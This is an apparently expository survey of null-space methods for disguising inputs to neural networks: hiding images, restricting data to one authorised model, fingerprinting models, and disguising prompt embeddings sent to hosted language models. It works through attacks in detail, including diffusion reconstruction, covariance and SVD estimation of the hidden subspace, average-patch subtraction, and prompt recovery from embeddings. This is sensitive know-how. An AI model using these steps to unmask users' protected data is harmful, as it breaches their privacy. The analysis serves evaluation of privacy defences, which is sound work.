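Infinitely many images differ from the released one only by a null-space vector. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can therefore determine the original, even with the network's parameters. This doesn't follow, because some of those images are far more probable than others. In the two-coordinate example, infinitely many values of $h$ are compatible with $u=2$, but most of the probability lies in a narrow range. Similarly, nearly all the images that fit a release look like static, so an attacker can dismiss them.

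Image restoration faces the same problem, with the blurred or damaged photograph in place of the used component. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, introduced a method called DDNM that keeps the known component of an image and uses a diffusion model to fill in the null space. (A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.) Applied to a disguised image, it would work like this:

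1. Project the released image to recover $x_{\text{used}}$, and start the diffusion model from random noise.
2. At each step, let the model estimate the finished image, $\hat x$.
3. Replace the used component of the estimate with the known one, giving $x_{\text{used}}+BB^\top\hat x$.
4. Add back the smaller amount of noise that the next step expects, and repeat until no noise is left.

The result matches the known component exactly and looks as natural as the diffusion model can make it. DDNM works for any known linear operation and needs no training beyond the diffusion model's own. To colour a grey photograph, for example, it treats the average of each pixel's red, green and blue values as known and generates the differences between them. An extended version, DDNM+, handles noisy measurements and enlarges images by factors up to 256.

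DDNM was tested on damaged photographs, not on images disguised using a network's null space. But a network's first layer is also a linear operation, and it often leaves more of the image intact than restoration methods need. Colouring starts from a third of an image's numbers, and enlarging by a factor of four in each direction starts from a sixteenth. Chen and colleagues' network uses 83% of the input dimensions, and even the ViT-small with 32×32 patches leaves an eighth of them for the attacker. Li and Short's digit classifier leaves only about one in 25, though handwritten digits are also much easier to guess than photographs.

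A restoration can look realistic but be inaccurate. If the known component fixes only the outline of a face, the diffusion model may fill in eyes and hair unlike the real person's. An attacker can generate several restorations from different random starts and trust the details that recur. Those details may still be wrong, because a model trained mostly on dark-haired people may give everyone dark hair, whatever the known component contains. A fair test would therefore compare the restored attributes with the true ones over many images, and with guesses made from the network's answer alone.

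*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) extends the idea to features from a network's intermediate layers. Its generator starts from a Gaussian that estimates the centre of the images that fit the features and how uncertain they are, then supplies the detail that the features don't determine. The paper treats such reconstructions partly as a benefit, because a person may need to see the image behind an alert from a camera. But a black-box inversion model can learn from pairs of images and features alone, so keeping the weights secret gives little protection if an attacker can run the device's part of the network on their own images.

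### Many releases reveal the null space

An attacker who has neither the weights nor access to the network may still be able to remove the noise after collecting enough releases. The argument that follows is a derivation, not an experimental result; neither Li and Short nor Chen and colleagues tested repeated releases. (In work on disguised prompts, researchers have measured a projection attack.)

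Suppose an owner releases many different images, each with fresh noise in the null space, $r=x+Bz$. If the entries of $z$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$ and don't depend on the image, the covariance of the releases is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r)=\operatorname{Cov}(x)+\sigma^2BB^\top .$$

The noise raises the variance by $\sigma^2$ in every null-space direction and only in those directions. If $\sigma^2$ is much larger than the variance of the images in any direction, the leading eigenvectors of the covariance nearly span the null space. The attacker computes these eigenvectors and projects them out of each release, which leaves approximately the component the network uses. For example, if three coordinates each have variance 1 and the noise adds variance 25 to the third, the variances become 1, 1 and 26, so the attacker can easily identify the noisy coordinate.

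Stronger noise hides a single image better from a casual viewer, but it also makes the null space easier to find. Weaker noise doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can estimate $\operatorname{Cov}(x)$ from public images and subtract it from the covariance of the noisy images. The difference is close to $\sigma^2BB^\top$, whose eigenvectors with large eigenvalues lie in the null space.

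The number of releases needed to reveal the null space depends on its dimension. If it has 512 dimensions, revealing all of them takes at least 512 releases, and an accurate estimate would take more. A vision transformer's null space can be revealed with far fewer releases than its dimension suggests, because the same matrix processes every patch. ViT-tiny ignores 112,896 dimensions of an image, but these are the same 576 dimensions repeated in each of 196 patches. If each patch receives independent noise, three images supply 588 noise samples, which is more than 576. Separating the noise from the picture would take more than three images, but far fewer than 112,896.

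Replacing the ignored component with that of another natural picture produces no such peak in variance, but it can still reveal which directions the network ignores. In Li and Short's method, the hidden picture and the cover are unrelated, so the used and ignored parts of a release are uncorrelated, unlike those of an ordinary picture. If both pictures come from the same population and $a=0.5$, the variance of the releases is 4% of normal in any used direction ($0.2^2$) and 25% in any ignored direction ($0.5^2$). An attacker with enough releases and ordinary pictures for comparison could look for directions with these two ratios and sort them into the two subspaces.

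The owner can't prevent this attack by moving the noise to a new subspace for each release, since the network has only one first-layer null space. If the owner uses a random part of it each time, the attacker just needs more releases to find the whole null space. To add noise that projection can't remove, the owner has to put it in directions the network uses, which reduces accuracy. Differential privacy offers a formal way to decide how much of this noise to add.

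## Altering data so that only one chosen model can use it

Two networks trained for the same task are usually insensitive to different directions, so noise that has no effect on one may make the other's outputs wrong. Wang and colleagues use this difference to alter data so that only one network, the authorised model, can use it, and they call the altered inputs non-transferable examples. A hospital could release scans that one diagnostic model processes normally but that are useless to every other model. The aim is to ensure that recipients use data only for the declared purpose (a rule called purpose limitation), even after the data have left their owner. The owner trusts whoever runs the authorised model and wants to prevent everyone else from using the data.

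An earlier scheme, *Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024), alters data so that only a chosen network can learn from them. It affects only training, so anyone can still run an already trained model on the data. Encrypted computation would prevent this, but Wang and colleagues found it still too slow for networks of this size.

The alteration counts as successful if the authorised model's accuracy falls by at most $\rho$ and every other model's accuracy on the altered data is more than $\gamma$ below the authorised model's.

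### The recoding

1. Resize, clip and normalise the image as the authorised model requires.
2. Decompose the model's first-layer matrix $W$ and keep the $k$ singular vectors whose gains are at most $\tau$. They form the columns of the private basis $B$.
3. Draw a random code $z$, a list of $k$ independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. Compute $\delta=Bz$ and rescale it to the chosen strength.
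5. Release $\tilde x=x+\delta$.

The owner does step 2 once per model and the other steps for every image. Those other steps take about 0.11 milliseconds for a 224×224 colour photograph. The method requires no training and no knowledge of the other models. It can be public, but the basis and the threshold must stay secret.

The owner also needs the authorised model's first-layer weights, which the provider has to share. If several owners receive the weights of the same model, each can compute the basis and remove the protection from the others' releases.

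### What the authorised model is guaranteed

The first-layer change is at most $\tau\|z\|$, as for any low-sensitivity subspace. The squared length of $z$ averages $k\sigma^2$ and has variance $2k\sigma^4$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its average, then gives

$$\|W\tilde x-Wx\|<\tau\sqrt{k\sigma^2+t}\quad\text{with probability at least}\quad 1-\frac{2k\sigma^4}{t^2}$$

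for any $t>0$. With $k=500$, $\sigma=1$ and $t=100$, the square root is $\sqrt{600}\approx24.5$ and the failure probability is at most $1{,}000/10{,}000=0.1$. The first-layer change therefore stays below $24.5\tau$ at least 90% of the time. Chebyshev's inequality is very cautious here, since a Gaussian code of this size exceeds the limit only about once in 700 draws.

To bound the loss of accuracy, Wang and colleagues assume that the later layers enlarge the first-layer change by a factor of at most $L$. If the winning score leads every other score by more than $\sqrt2\,L\tau\sqrt{k\sigma^2+t}$ on all but a share $\eta$ of inputs, accuracy falls by at most $\eta+2k\sigma^4/t^2$. In the example, the second term alone allows a loss of 10 percentage points. Raising $t$ to 1,000 reduces that to 0.1 points, while the limit on the first-layer change rises only from $24.5\tau$ to $38.7\tau$.

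### Why the change should disrupt other models

The effect on another model depends on how far its sensitive directions overlap with the authorised model's low-sensitivity subspace. Let $V'$ contain the other model's singular vectors for all but its $k$ smallest gains. The misalignment between the two models is

$$\alpha=\|V'^\top B\|_2 ,$$

the largest component that a unit step in the authorised model's low-sensitivity subspace can have in the other model's sensitive directions. It is 0 if the two models share the same low-sensitivity subspace, and 1 if some direction that one ignores lies entirely among the directions to which the other responds.

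In the three-gain map, the second and third axes span the low-sensitivity subspace. Suppose another model has a single sensitive direction, $(0.8,0.6,0)$, with a gain of 3, so $\alpha=0.6$. A unit step along the second axis changes the first model's output by 0.1 and the other model's by at least $3\times0.6=1.8$.

Let $W'$ be the other model's first-layer matrix and $s'$ the smallest gain among its sensitive directions. Wang and colleagues prove that

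$$\|W'\delta\|-\|W\delta\|\ \ge\ c\,\alpha\,s'\sigma-\tau\sqrt{k\sigma^2+t}$$

except with a probability of at most $0.8c+2k\sigma^4/t^2$. The constant $c$ is free, and a larger value gives a bigger gap with less certainty. In words, the other model's first layer moves further than the authorised model's by an amount that grows with their misalignment.

This guarantee is often uninformative because its right-hand side need not be positive. With the same $k$, $\sigma$ and $t$ as before and $c=0.5$, the probability is about 0.5 and the right-hand side is $0.5\alpha s'-24.5\tau$. Since $\alpha$ is at most 1, the right-hand side is positive only if $s'$ is more than 49 times $\tau$. But if the other model has a similar list of gains, $s'$ is the first gain above the cut and may be barely larger than $\tau$. The bound is weak because the proof counts all 500 components of the code for the authorised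 model and only one for the other. This weakness disappears when the authorised model ignores the chosen directions exactly, because $\tau$ is then zero.

The average change in the embedding gives a better idea of the gap between models. At least 384 of ViT-B's 768 patch directions have gains below 0.05. Random noise with $\sigma=1$ in 384 of these directions changes the patch's embedding by a root mean square of at most $0.05\sqrt{384}\approx1$. In a model with the same gains but randomly oriented singular vectors, the same noise causes a root-mean-square change of at least $\sqrt{123}\approx11$. This is because ViT-B's mean gain is 0.567, so its squared gains add up to at least $768\times0.567^2\approx247$, and a random half of the directions accounts for half of that sum on average.

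Real networks aren't randomly oriented relative to each other. An earlier version of the paper assumed that a trained network's first-layer singular vectors coincide with the principal components of its data. If that were exactly true, and the gains followed the same order, all networks trained on the same photographs would share their low-sensitivity directions, so $\alpha$ would be zero and the method would not work.

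Extending the lower bound to the whole network requires a further assumption, called a co-Lipschitz condition, that each later layer preserves at least some fixed fraction of the distance between the original and altered inputs it receives. ReLU violates this in general, since it sends both −1 and −2 to 0. Wang and colleagues require the condition only for the particular pair $x$ and $\tilde x$, where it may well hold, but an owner can't check it for a model they have never seen. A change in the output also doesn't have to change the answer, since all the class scores may rise together. The claim that other models fail therefore rests on experiments.

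### Accuracy across five image classifiers

Wang and colleagues altered images for each of five classifiers, then tested all five on each altered set. DeiT-B is a vision transformer with the same patch size as ViT-B, and MambaVision-T combines a transformer with Mamba, another design for processing sequences. Both tables show accuracy in percent, with a row for each authorised model and a column for each model that classifies the images.

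On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%:

| Authorised model | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | SwinV2-T | DeiT-B | MambaVision-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 98.2 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7 | 12.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| ViT-B | 10.5 | 98.7 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| SwinV2-T | 15.6 | 11.7 | 88.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| DeiT-B | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| MambaVision-T | 17.6 | 7.0 | 13.7 | 11.3 | 94.5 |

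On ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%:

| Authorised model | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | SwinV2-T | DeiT-B | MambaVision-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 80.3 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B | 0.0 | 81.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SwinV2-T | 9.1 | 4.3 | 71.7 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| DeiT-B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.3 | 1.0 |
| MambaVision-T | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 81.0 |

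Four of the five authorised models lost less than 1.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet. SwinV2-T, which uses small patches, lost more, and the images altered for it were also the ones that other models classified most accurately.

Wang and colleagues found that sharing the authorised model's architecture did not help other models use the altered data. Models with the same architecture but different weights had accuracies of 8.2% to 21.0% on CIFAR-10 and at most 1.2% on ImageNet. The JPEG compression that lowered the authorised ViT-B's accuracy by about 30 points did not raise the other models' accuracy above chance.

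They also tested two models that answer questions about images, using the MMBench benchmark. The authorised InternVL3-1B scored 72.7% on the original images and 72.6% on the altered ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 78.8% to 18.3%. Given one altered photograph of a Manhattan street, InternVL3 described the traffic. GPT-5 described coloured static with "a subtle grid structure", and Grok 4 took the picture for a stereogram, a repeating pattern that hides a three-dimensional image.

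Words can't be changed by small amounts, so for the language models BERT and RoBERTa, the method recodes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. Authorised models scored within two points of normal on seven language tasks. Unauthorised models scored lower on all seven, but some of the drops were only partial. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, unauthorised RoBERTa still scored 63.5, down from 87.5.

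### How large the changes are, and what the owner has to send

Wang and colleagues measure the strength of the change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. If $r$ is the root mean square change per value, then

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r},$$

so lower numbers mean stronger changes. The accuracy tables use 20 dB. On an ordinary pixel scale from 0 to 255 that would be a change of 25.5, a tenth of the range. Gaussian noise of that strength cost the network of Chen and colleagues about 32 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is bad but a long way from total failure.

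Wang and colleagues use a different scale. They apply the formula to normalised inputs, whose values lie roughly between −3 and 3, but keep the peak at 255. Taken literally, 20 dB is then a change of 25.5 to numbers that rarely exceed 3, and 0 dB is a change of 255. This fits the finding that GPT-5 could not detect any trace of the street. It also makes the collapse of the other models less surprising, because noise this strong will overwhelm any network that doesn't ignore almost exactly the same directions.

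ResNet-50 kept its 80.2% on ImageNet even at 0 dB. The paper doesn't state how the recodings at that strength are stored, which affects how much of the picture survives. To cover values from −765 to 765 (three standard deviations either way), an 8-bit file would need steps of 6, as wide as the whole range of the original picture. 16-bit (half-precision) numbers have steps of 0.125 to 0.25 around 255, so they would keep a coarse version. 32-bit numbers have steps of a few hundred-thousandths, which is ample, but the file is four times the size of an uncompressed 8-bit image. Saving the strongest recodings as ordinary image files would probably make them unusable even for the authorised model.

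Overlapping patches cause a further problem for ResNet-50 and MambaVision-T. The guarantee for these two models covers only "the local form used for authorized evaluation", so the authorised ResNet-50 seems to have received its patches separately. Those patches together contain about 12 times as many numbers as the image.

The measurements support the same conclusion. At 0 dB, the change to a colour photograph has a Euclidean length of about $255\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx99{,}000$, yet ResNet-50's activations moved by only 0.19 at the first point measured. That gain of about two millionths is roughly what rounding error would produce for an exact null vector. Single patches have exact null vectors, but the whole image generically has none, so the 80.2% is weak evidence that an unmodified ResNet-50 could use a recoded image. The results for ViT-B, DeiT-B and SwinV2-T don't have this problem,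 because their patches don't overlap.

### Attacks by reconstruction and retraining

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In the first, a network trained to clean up images tried to recover the original. It learned either from pairs of recoded images or from recoded images paired with clean ones. The table gives the PSNR of the result, in decibels:

| Noise on the image | Before | Trained on recoded pairs | Trained with clean originals |
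|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 15.8 | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| Recoding | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Recoding, attacker has the model | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |

The best gain against the recoding was 0.7 dB. These scores are suspiciously low. For a photograph whose pixels have a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range, a blank rectangle of the right average brightness would score 12 dB on the ordinary pixel scale. A network trained with clean originals that can't beat a blank rectangle has failed to learn, and its failure is weak evidence about how much of the picture can be recovered.

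The last row is even stranger, because an attacker who has the model can remove the added change completely by projection, but the cleaning network evidently did nothing like that.

In the second attack, outsiders retrained their own classifiers on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images made with the real recoding for the authorised ViT-B. They had as many of these images as they wanted. After three epochs (passes through the training data), all five classifiers still had 10% to 11% accuracy. Training for thirty epochs or using a larger transformer didn't help.

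The authorised model was 96.2% accurate in the same test, so the altered images still contain the information needed to label them. One attacker used a ViT-B, the same architecture as the authorised model, but training didn't find weights that worked, even though the authorised model's weights do. This is plausibly because the attacker must bring hundreds of first-layer gains close to zero before the image becomes discernible, and until then the noise obscures the signal that training relies on. An attacker who removed the noise first would face a much easier problem.

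### Attacks that estimate the subspace

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who estimated the subspace could project the change away without access to the authorised model, but they report no test of this. Three ways of doing it follow from the method's description, though these are derivations, not experimental results.

An attacker who has some originals and their recoded versions can subtract each original from its recoded version to get a vector $\delta$ in the private subspace. If that subspace has 500 dimensions, 500 independent differences determine it, and the attacker can then clean any later release. The reconstruction attacker trained with clean originals had this kind of data.

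For ViT-type models, even a single image may be enough. The appendix describes one change $\delta$ for a patch, repeated identically in every patch. If $x_p$ is patch $p$ of the original, the release contains $\tilde x_p=x_p+\delta$, and subtracting the average of all $P$ patches gives

$$\tilde x_p-\frac1P\sum_q\tilde x_q=x_p-\frac1P\sum_q x_q .$$

Subtracting the average patch from every patch removes the change, whatever the basis and however strong the noise. Suppose three one-pixel patches hold 2, 5 and 8, and the owner adds 100 to each. The released values are 102, 105 and 108, and subtracting their average leaves −3, 0 and 3, the same as for the originals. The attacker loses only the picture's average patch, which for ViT-B is 768 of 150,528 numbers, and an average patch from public photographs would be a reasonable substitute. The references to a "grid" in GPT-5's output and a stereogram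 in Grok's suggest that the repetition was visible in the street picture.

The owner can block this by drawing a new code for every patch, without making the authorised model perform worse. But each image then contains 196 separate samples of the noise, which makes it easier to find the subspace from the covariance of many releases.

The simplest attack applies when the authorised model is public, as the pretrained models in these experiments were. The attacker computes a basis for each well-known model, projects the released data with each basis, and checks which result looks like a photograph.

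Wang and colleagues reply that the basis is private and that the owner can vary the chosen directions, the strength and the random codes from one release to the next. But varying the directions within one subspace only means that the attacker has to collect more releases. The earlier version of the paper adds that resizing and compression would interfere with a fixed projection. That is true of images that have been resized or compressed, but it doesn't protect the release itself, which has to reach the authorised model intact and which an attacker can copy in the same form.

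The paper calls the recoded images a "ciphertext" but notes in a footnote that this is an analogy and the method isn't encryption. The recoding stops someone who feeds the data straight into another model, which is how much casual reuse happens. To protect the data from someone willing to do some linear algebra, an owner would need to keep it encrypted until the authorised model runs, and the recoding would then add little protection.

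### Using ignored directions as a fingerprint

The same mismatch between models can help to identify one. Chen and colleagues note that null-space changes usually don't transfer from one network to another, and propose them as model fingerprints. An owner who suspects that a remote service is running a copy of their network could proceed as follows:

1. Take an ordinary input $x$ and record the service's scores.
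2. Send $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a large vector from the null space of the owner's first layer.
3. Send $x$ with equally large random noise.

If the scores stay the same in step 2 and change in step 3, the service's first layer ignores the owner's directions. Step 3 rules out a service that gives every input the same scores, which would also pass step 2. An unrelated network is unlikely to produce a false match, because a first layer that ignored a random subspace as large as the one in Chen and colleagues' modified ResNet-50 would still receive about 83% of the squared length of $\delta$.

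Bradshaw's molecule rotations are a fingerprint of this type that uses the whole network. A first-layer fingerprint is less specific because many models start from the same pretrained network and keep its first layer frozen, so all of them would match.

A thief can also erase it by adding a small matrix $E$ to the first layer's weights, which changes the layer's response to $\delta$ from zero to $E\delta$. If $\delta$ has length 1,000, a gain of 0.001 along it is enough to move the layer's output by 1. The output for ordinary images barely changes, because they have far smaller components in that direction. A shorter $\delta$ would withstand larger changes to the weights but would distinguish different networks less clearly.

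Even innocent changes can have this effect. In *Characteristic Examples*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to make fingerprints that survive pruning (the removal of unimportant weights to make a network smaller) and don't match unrelated models. They warn that methods built on impractical assumptions may produce many false matches. Null-space fingerprints can instead miss true matches. Suppose a unit has weights $(1,\,0.1)$, so that moving the input along $(0.1,\,-1)$ doesn't change its output. Pruning the smaller weight leaves $(1,\,0)$. Moving the input by 100 times $(0.1,\,-1)$ now changes the output by 10, so the owner would conclude that the pruned copy was someone else's network.

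## Disguising prompts sent to a hosted language model

The recoding in the previous section hides data from everyone except whoever runs the authorised model. Users of a hosted language model often want its answers without letting the company that runs it read their medical notes or internal documents. The client (the user's own device) could alter the prompt in ways that barely affect the model's output, and the host could run its usual model on the altered prompt.

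### What the host receives

As with BERT and RoBERTa in the previous section, this method changes the embeddings, not the words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in an embedding table that holds one vector per token. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on vectors, so the client can do the lookup itself, alter the vectors and send only those. The host doesn't need to change its model, but it must accept vectors in place of text.

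Sending the vectors unaltered hides nothing, because the embedding table of an open-weight model is public and the host can find the row that matches each vector. Slightly altered vectors are almost as easy to read, because tokens lie far apart. *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the embedding space as highly sparse. For example, two perpendicular token vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart, so a vector moved by less than 0.7 is still closer to its original position than to the other token. Random noise has to be much larger than that to confuse tokens, because very little of it points from one token towards another. Noise that large usually ruins the model's answer.

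Running the first few layers on the client doesn't keep the prompt private either. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts with nearly perfect accuracy from hidden states, the vectors that pass between a model's layers. Their attack also worked against several defences that shuffled the vectors or added noise.

*Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (Roopa and Roopa, 2026) lists things the host can see however the client disguises the prompt: the prompt's length, the request's timing, and the answer, which the host generates. If the client asks for a summary of a medical record, the summary therefore reveals much of the record to the host.

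### Vectors that give nearly the same answer

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, proposed replacing each embedding $h$ with a vector $z$ that meets two conditions:

$$D\big(f(h),f(z)\big)\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\cos(h,z)|\le\epsilon .$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the model, $D$ measures the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are small. The paper calls the set of vectors that meet the first condition the semantic null space. It is a level set with some thickness, and it differs from one prompt to the next. It is not a subspace, so it is not a null space in the usual sense. The second condition makes $z$ nearly perpendicular to $h$, so that a search for the nearest token fails.

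OSNIP also keeps the length of $z$ equal to that of $h$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the change $z-h$ must be at least $\sqrt{1.8}\approx1.34$ times as long as $h$. The Jacobian at $h$ does not reliably predict the effect of a change that large, so Cao and colleagues train a network, called an encryptor, to find suitable vectors.

Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one disguises it only weakly. Suppose a model uses only the first of two numbers, and the client replaces $(1,1)$ with $(1,-1)$. The new vector is perpendicular to the old one and gives the same output, but anyone who sees it can still read the number the model uses.

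### What the existence theorem assumes

The paper proves a theorem about when such vectors exist. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all directions in which a vector of length $\|h\|$ would preserve the output. If $d$ is the number of dimensions and

$$\alpha>2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-2)\epsilon^2}{2}\right),$$

then at least one vector meets both conditions. The proof is simple. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to $h$. The right-hand side is an upper limit on the share of directions that are not, so any larger set of directions must include some that are.

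For $d=5{,}120$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the required share is about $1.5\times10^{-11}$. The theorem assumes this requirement is met instead of proving it, though it looks easy to satisfy, and Cao and colleagues don't estimate $\alpha$ for any model. Random sampling couldn't determine whether a model meets the requirement, since at that rate a single success would take about 65 billion attempts on average.

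A rough calculation suggests that the condition could easily fail. Suppose the output stays the same only if ten independent components of the vector stay within a tenth of a standard deviation of their original values, with the standard deviation taken across random directions. A random direction matches one component with a probability of at most 8%, and all ten with a probability of at most about $10^{-11}$, which is already too low to meet the condition. Adding dimensions lowers the required share, but it may also lower $\alpha$ if larger models depend on more components.

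The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so suitable vectors may exist even when it fails. For example, a linear model that uses ten components out of 5,120 has a null space of 5,110 dimensions. Training does find suitable vectors, which is the better evidence that they exist. The theorem also covers only one vector, whereas all of a prompt's vectors must change together without spoiling the answer. It has no bearing on secrecy, since an attacker may be able to recover $h$ from $z$ however many suitable vectors there are.

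### Training and results

In OSNIP, a trusted third party trains the encryptor using gradients from the host's model, whose weights stay fixed. The encryptor takes an embedding and a secret key $k$ that belongs to the user, and returns $z=R(h,k)$. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions from $h$ and from $z$
- a penalty on $|\cos(h,z)|$ wherever it exceeds $\epsilon$
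- a penalty whenever two different keys turn the same $h$ into vectors less than a set distance apart.

The last two terms start with little weight, and their weight drops again whenever the predictions worsen too much. The training data consisted of 65,000 examples, four fifths general instructions and one fifth science questions.

Cao and colleagues tested four models on ten question sets, a text-prediction task and a summarisation task. The table shows average accuracy on the questions and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, each without and with OSNIP. It also shows the results of two attacks. The nearest-neighbour attack succeeds if the true token is among the ten closest to $z$. The vocabulary-matching attack, from Thomas and colleagues, rebuilds the prompt one token at a time by finding the token whose hidden state is closest to the observed one. The figures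 here are for the first layer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Nearest neighbour | Matching, all tokens | Matching, without stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.3 → 48.0 | 8.63 → 11.27 | 6.6% | 40.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.7 → 58.8 | 9.63 → 12.58 | 2.1% | 37.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7 → 70.8 | 7.59 → 7.69 | 0% | 38.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 → 74.8 | 6.73 → 6.94 | 0% | 48.1% | 17.6% |

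The two larger models lost very little. The smallest model's average accuracy rose, but only because its accuracy on one sentiment test jumped from 58.0% to 73.3%. Its average on the other nine tests fell by about one point, and its perplexity rose by 31%.

The paper describes OSNIP's privacy as near "zero-leakage", but only the nearest-neighbour column supports that description. Cao and colleagues point out that most of the tokens recovered by matching were stop words such as "the" and "is". But matching also recovered more than a sixth of the tokens that weren't stop words from the largest model, which could be enough to expose a diagnosis.

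They also compared the hidden states for a disguised prompt with those for the original, layer by layer. The states were dissimilar at the input but soon became similar, whereas with random noise of the same length, the similarity did not consistently recover. This explains why the disguise preserves the model's answers, but the host computes those later states and can read them too. A stronger attack might train a decoder on later-layer states from ordinary text and apply it to the disguised prompt. Vocabulary matching also uses later-layer states and recovered at most about 18% of tokens other than stop words, but it feeds each guess into the next step, so early mistakes can cause later ones.

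### How much depends on the key

The most revealing experiment in the paper gives the attacker the encryptor's weights. Cao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-32B with three versions of the encryptor:

| Encryptor | Attacker uses the wrong key | Attacker uses the right key |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 100% of tokens recovered (no key needed) | – |
| Key, but no penalty for similar outputs | 100% | 100% |
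| Full OSNIP | 0% | 100% |

An attacker without the weights recovered at most 0.01% from any version. If the attacker has the weights, all of the protection comes from the key, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The encryptor trained without the penalty did not use the key, as the middle row shows.

The 0% in the last row shows that guessing a key at random doesn't work, but an attacker might not need the key. The penalty only requires that different keys give well-separated outputs, and these could all lie in the same small subspace. For example, if one key adds $(0,0,5)$ to an embedding and another adds $(0,0,-5)$, the results are 10 apart, but deleting the third coordinate removes both changes. An attacker with the encryptor could look for such a subspace by running the encryptor with many keys they choose. Cao and colleagues report no test of this.

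Reusing a key creates another risk. Many prompts contain standard instructions or quotations from public documents, which an attacker may know and can compare with the altered vectors. The client can reduce this risk by drawing a new key for every prompt, since the host never needs the key. The version of *OSNIP* presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026 describes "distinct perturbations under fresh keys". Its title also changed from "Breaking" the trilemma of privacy, utility and efficiency to "Balancing" it.

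### A test on Qwen3.8-27B

In October 2026 Roopa and Roopa tested a similar method without a key on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 5,120 numbers per embedding and 248,320 rows in its table. Their transform reads the whole prompt, compresses each embedding to 1,024 numbers, processes these with three transformer layers, and expands the result into a displacement $\Delta$. The client then sends

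$$z=h+a\Delta,$$

where the strength $a$ is normally 1. Two occurrences of a word in different contexts get different displacements. Formatting tokens stay as they are, because the host's chat template makes them public anyway. As in OSNIP, training rewards unchanged predictions and penalises vectors that point the same way as the originals. It used 800 short instruction prompts.

The model answered 1,490 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the original embeddings and once with the disguised ones. Accuracy fell from 82.3% (1,226 correct answers) to 80.7% (1,203). Disguising the embeddings made 68 correct answers wrong and 45 wrong answers correct. The paper's "break rate", the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, was 5.5%.

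The breaks occurred mostly where the model had barely preferred the correct answer. The table groups the originally correct answers by the gap between the top two scores before the disguise:

| Gap between the top two scores | Questions | Answers broken | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 73 | 29 | 39.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 85 | 17 | 20.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 161 | 11 | 6.8% |
| 2 to 4 | 310 | 8 | 2.6% |
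| 4 or more | 597 | 3 | 0.5% |

The repairs also came from near-ties, as expected if the disguise shifts every score slightly in either direction. If breaks and repairs were equally likely, a difference as large as 68 breaks against 45 repairs would arise about 4% of the time. The score shifts barely change average accuracy, because breaks and repairs cancel. But 113 questions changed between right and wrong, and the repairs don't help a user who relied on one of the 68 broken answers. OSNIP's figures for retained performance, which range from 98.5% to 101.5%, could hide a similar amount of change.

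Multiple-choice questions can't show how the disguise affects longer answers. In a small pilot with free-text answers, the disguise made 3 of 70 correct answers wrong, too few cases to support a conclusion.

Roopa and Roopa measured the disguise by its hiding rate, the share of content tokens whose altered vector is no longer closest to the original token. The rate averaged 30.1% on the multiple-choice questions. It was higher for short prompts like those in training, reaching 59.7% on a separate set of 96 instructions, and dropped to 13.0% for questions longer than 384 tokens.

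Lowering the strength $a$ didn't give a better compromise. At $a=0.8$ the hiding rate was only 1.1%, but 48 answers broke. At $a=0.5$ it was zero, and 33 answers broke. The hiding rate changes only when a vector crosses the boundary between two tokens' regions, but any movement changes the model's scores. Training with a heavier penalty for pointing the same way raised the hiding rate to 35–40%, but roughly doubled the number of broken answers.

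### Removing the disguise

The attack that defeated this transform uses only linear algebra:

1. Get a copy of any transform trained by the same recipe.
2. Run it on known text and subtract the original embeddings, which leaves the displacements.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of these displacements and keep the 64 leading directions as the columns of $B$.
4. Replace each intercepted vector $z$ with $z-BB^\top z$.
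5. Find the nearest token in the public table.

The attack recovered all 2,794 content tokens in the 96 instructions, even though 59.7% of the tokens in those prompts had counted as hidden under the hiding rate.

An example with three dimensions shows how both results can be true. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings $(3,1,0)$ and $(1,3,4)$, and the client adds 5 to the third coordinate of the first. The result, $(3,1,5)$, is 5 away from its own token and 3 away from the other, so a nearest-neighbour search picks the wrong token. Once the attacker deletes the third coordinate, the remaining two match the original token exactly.

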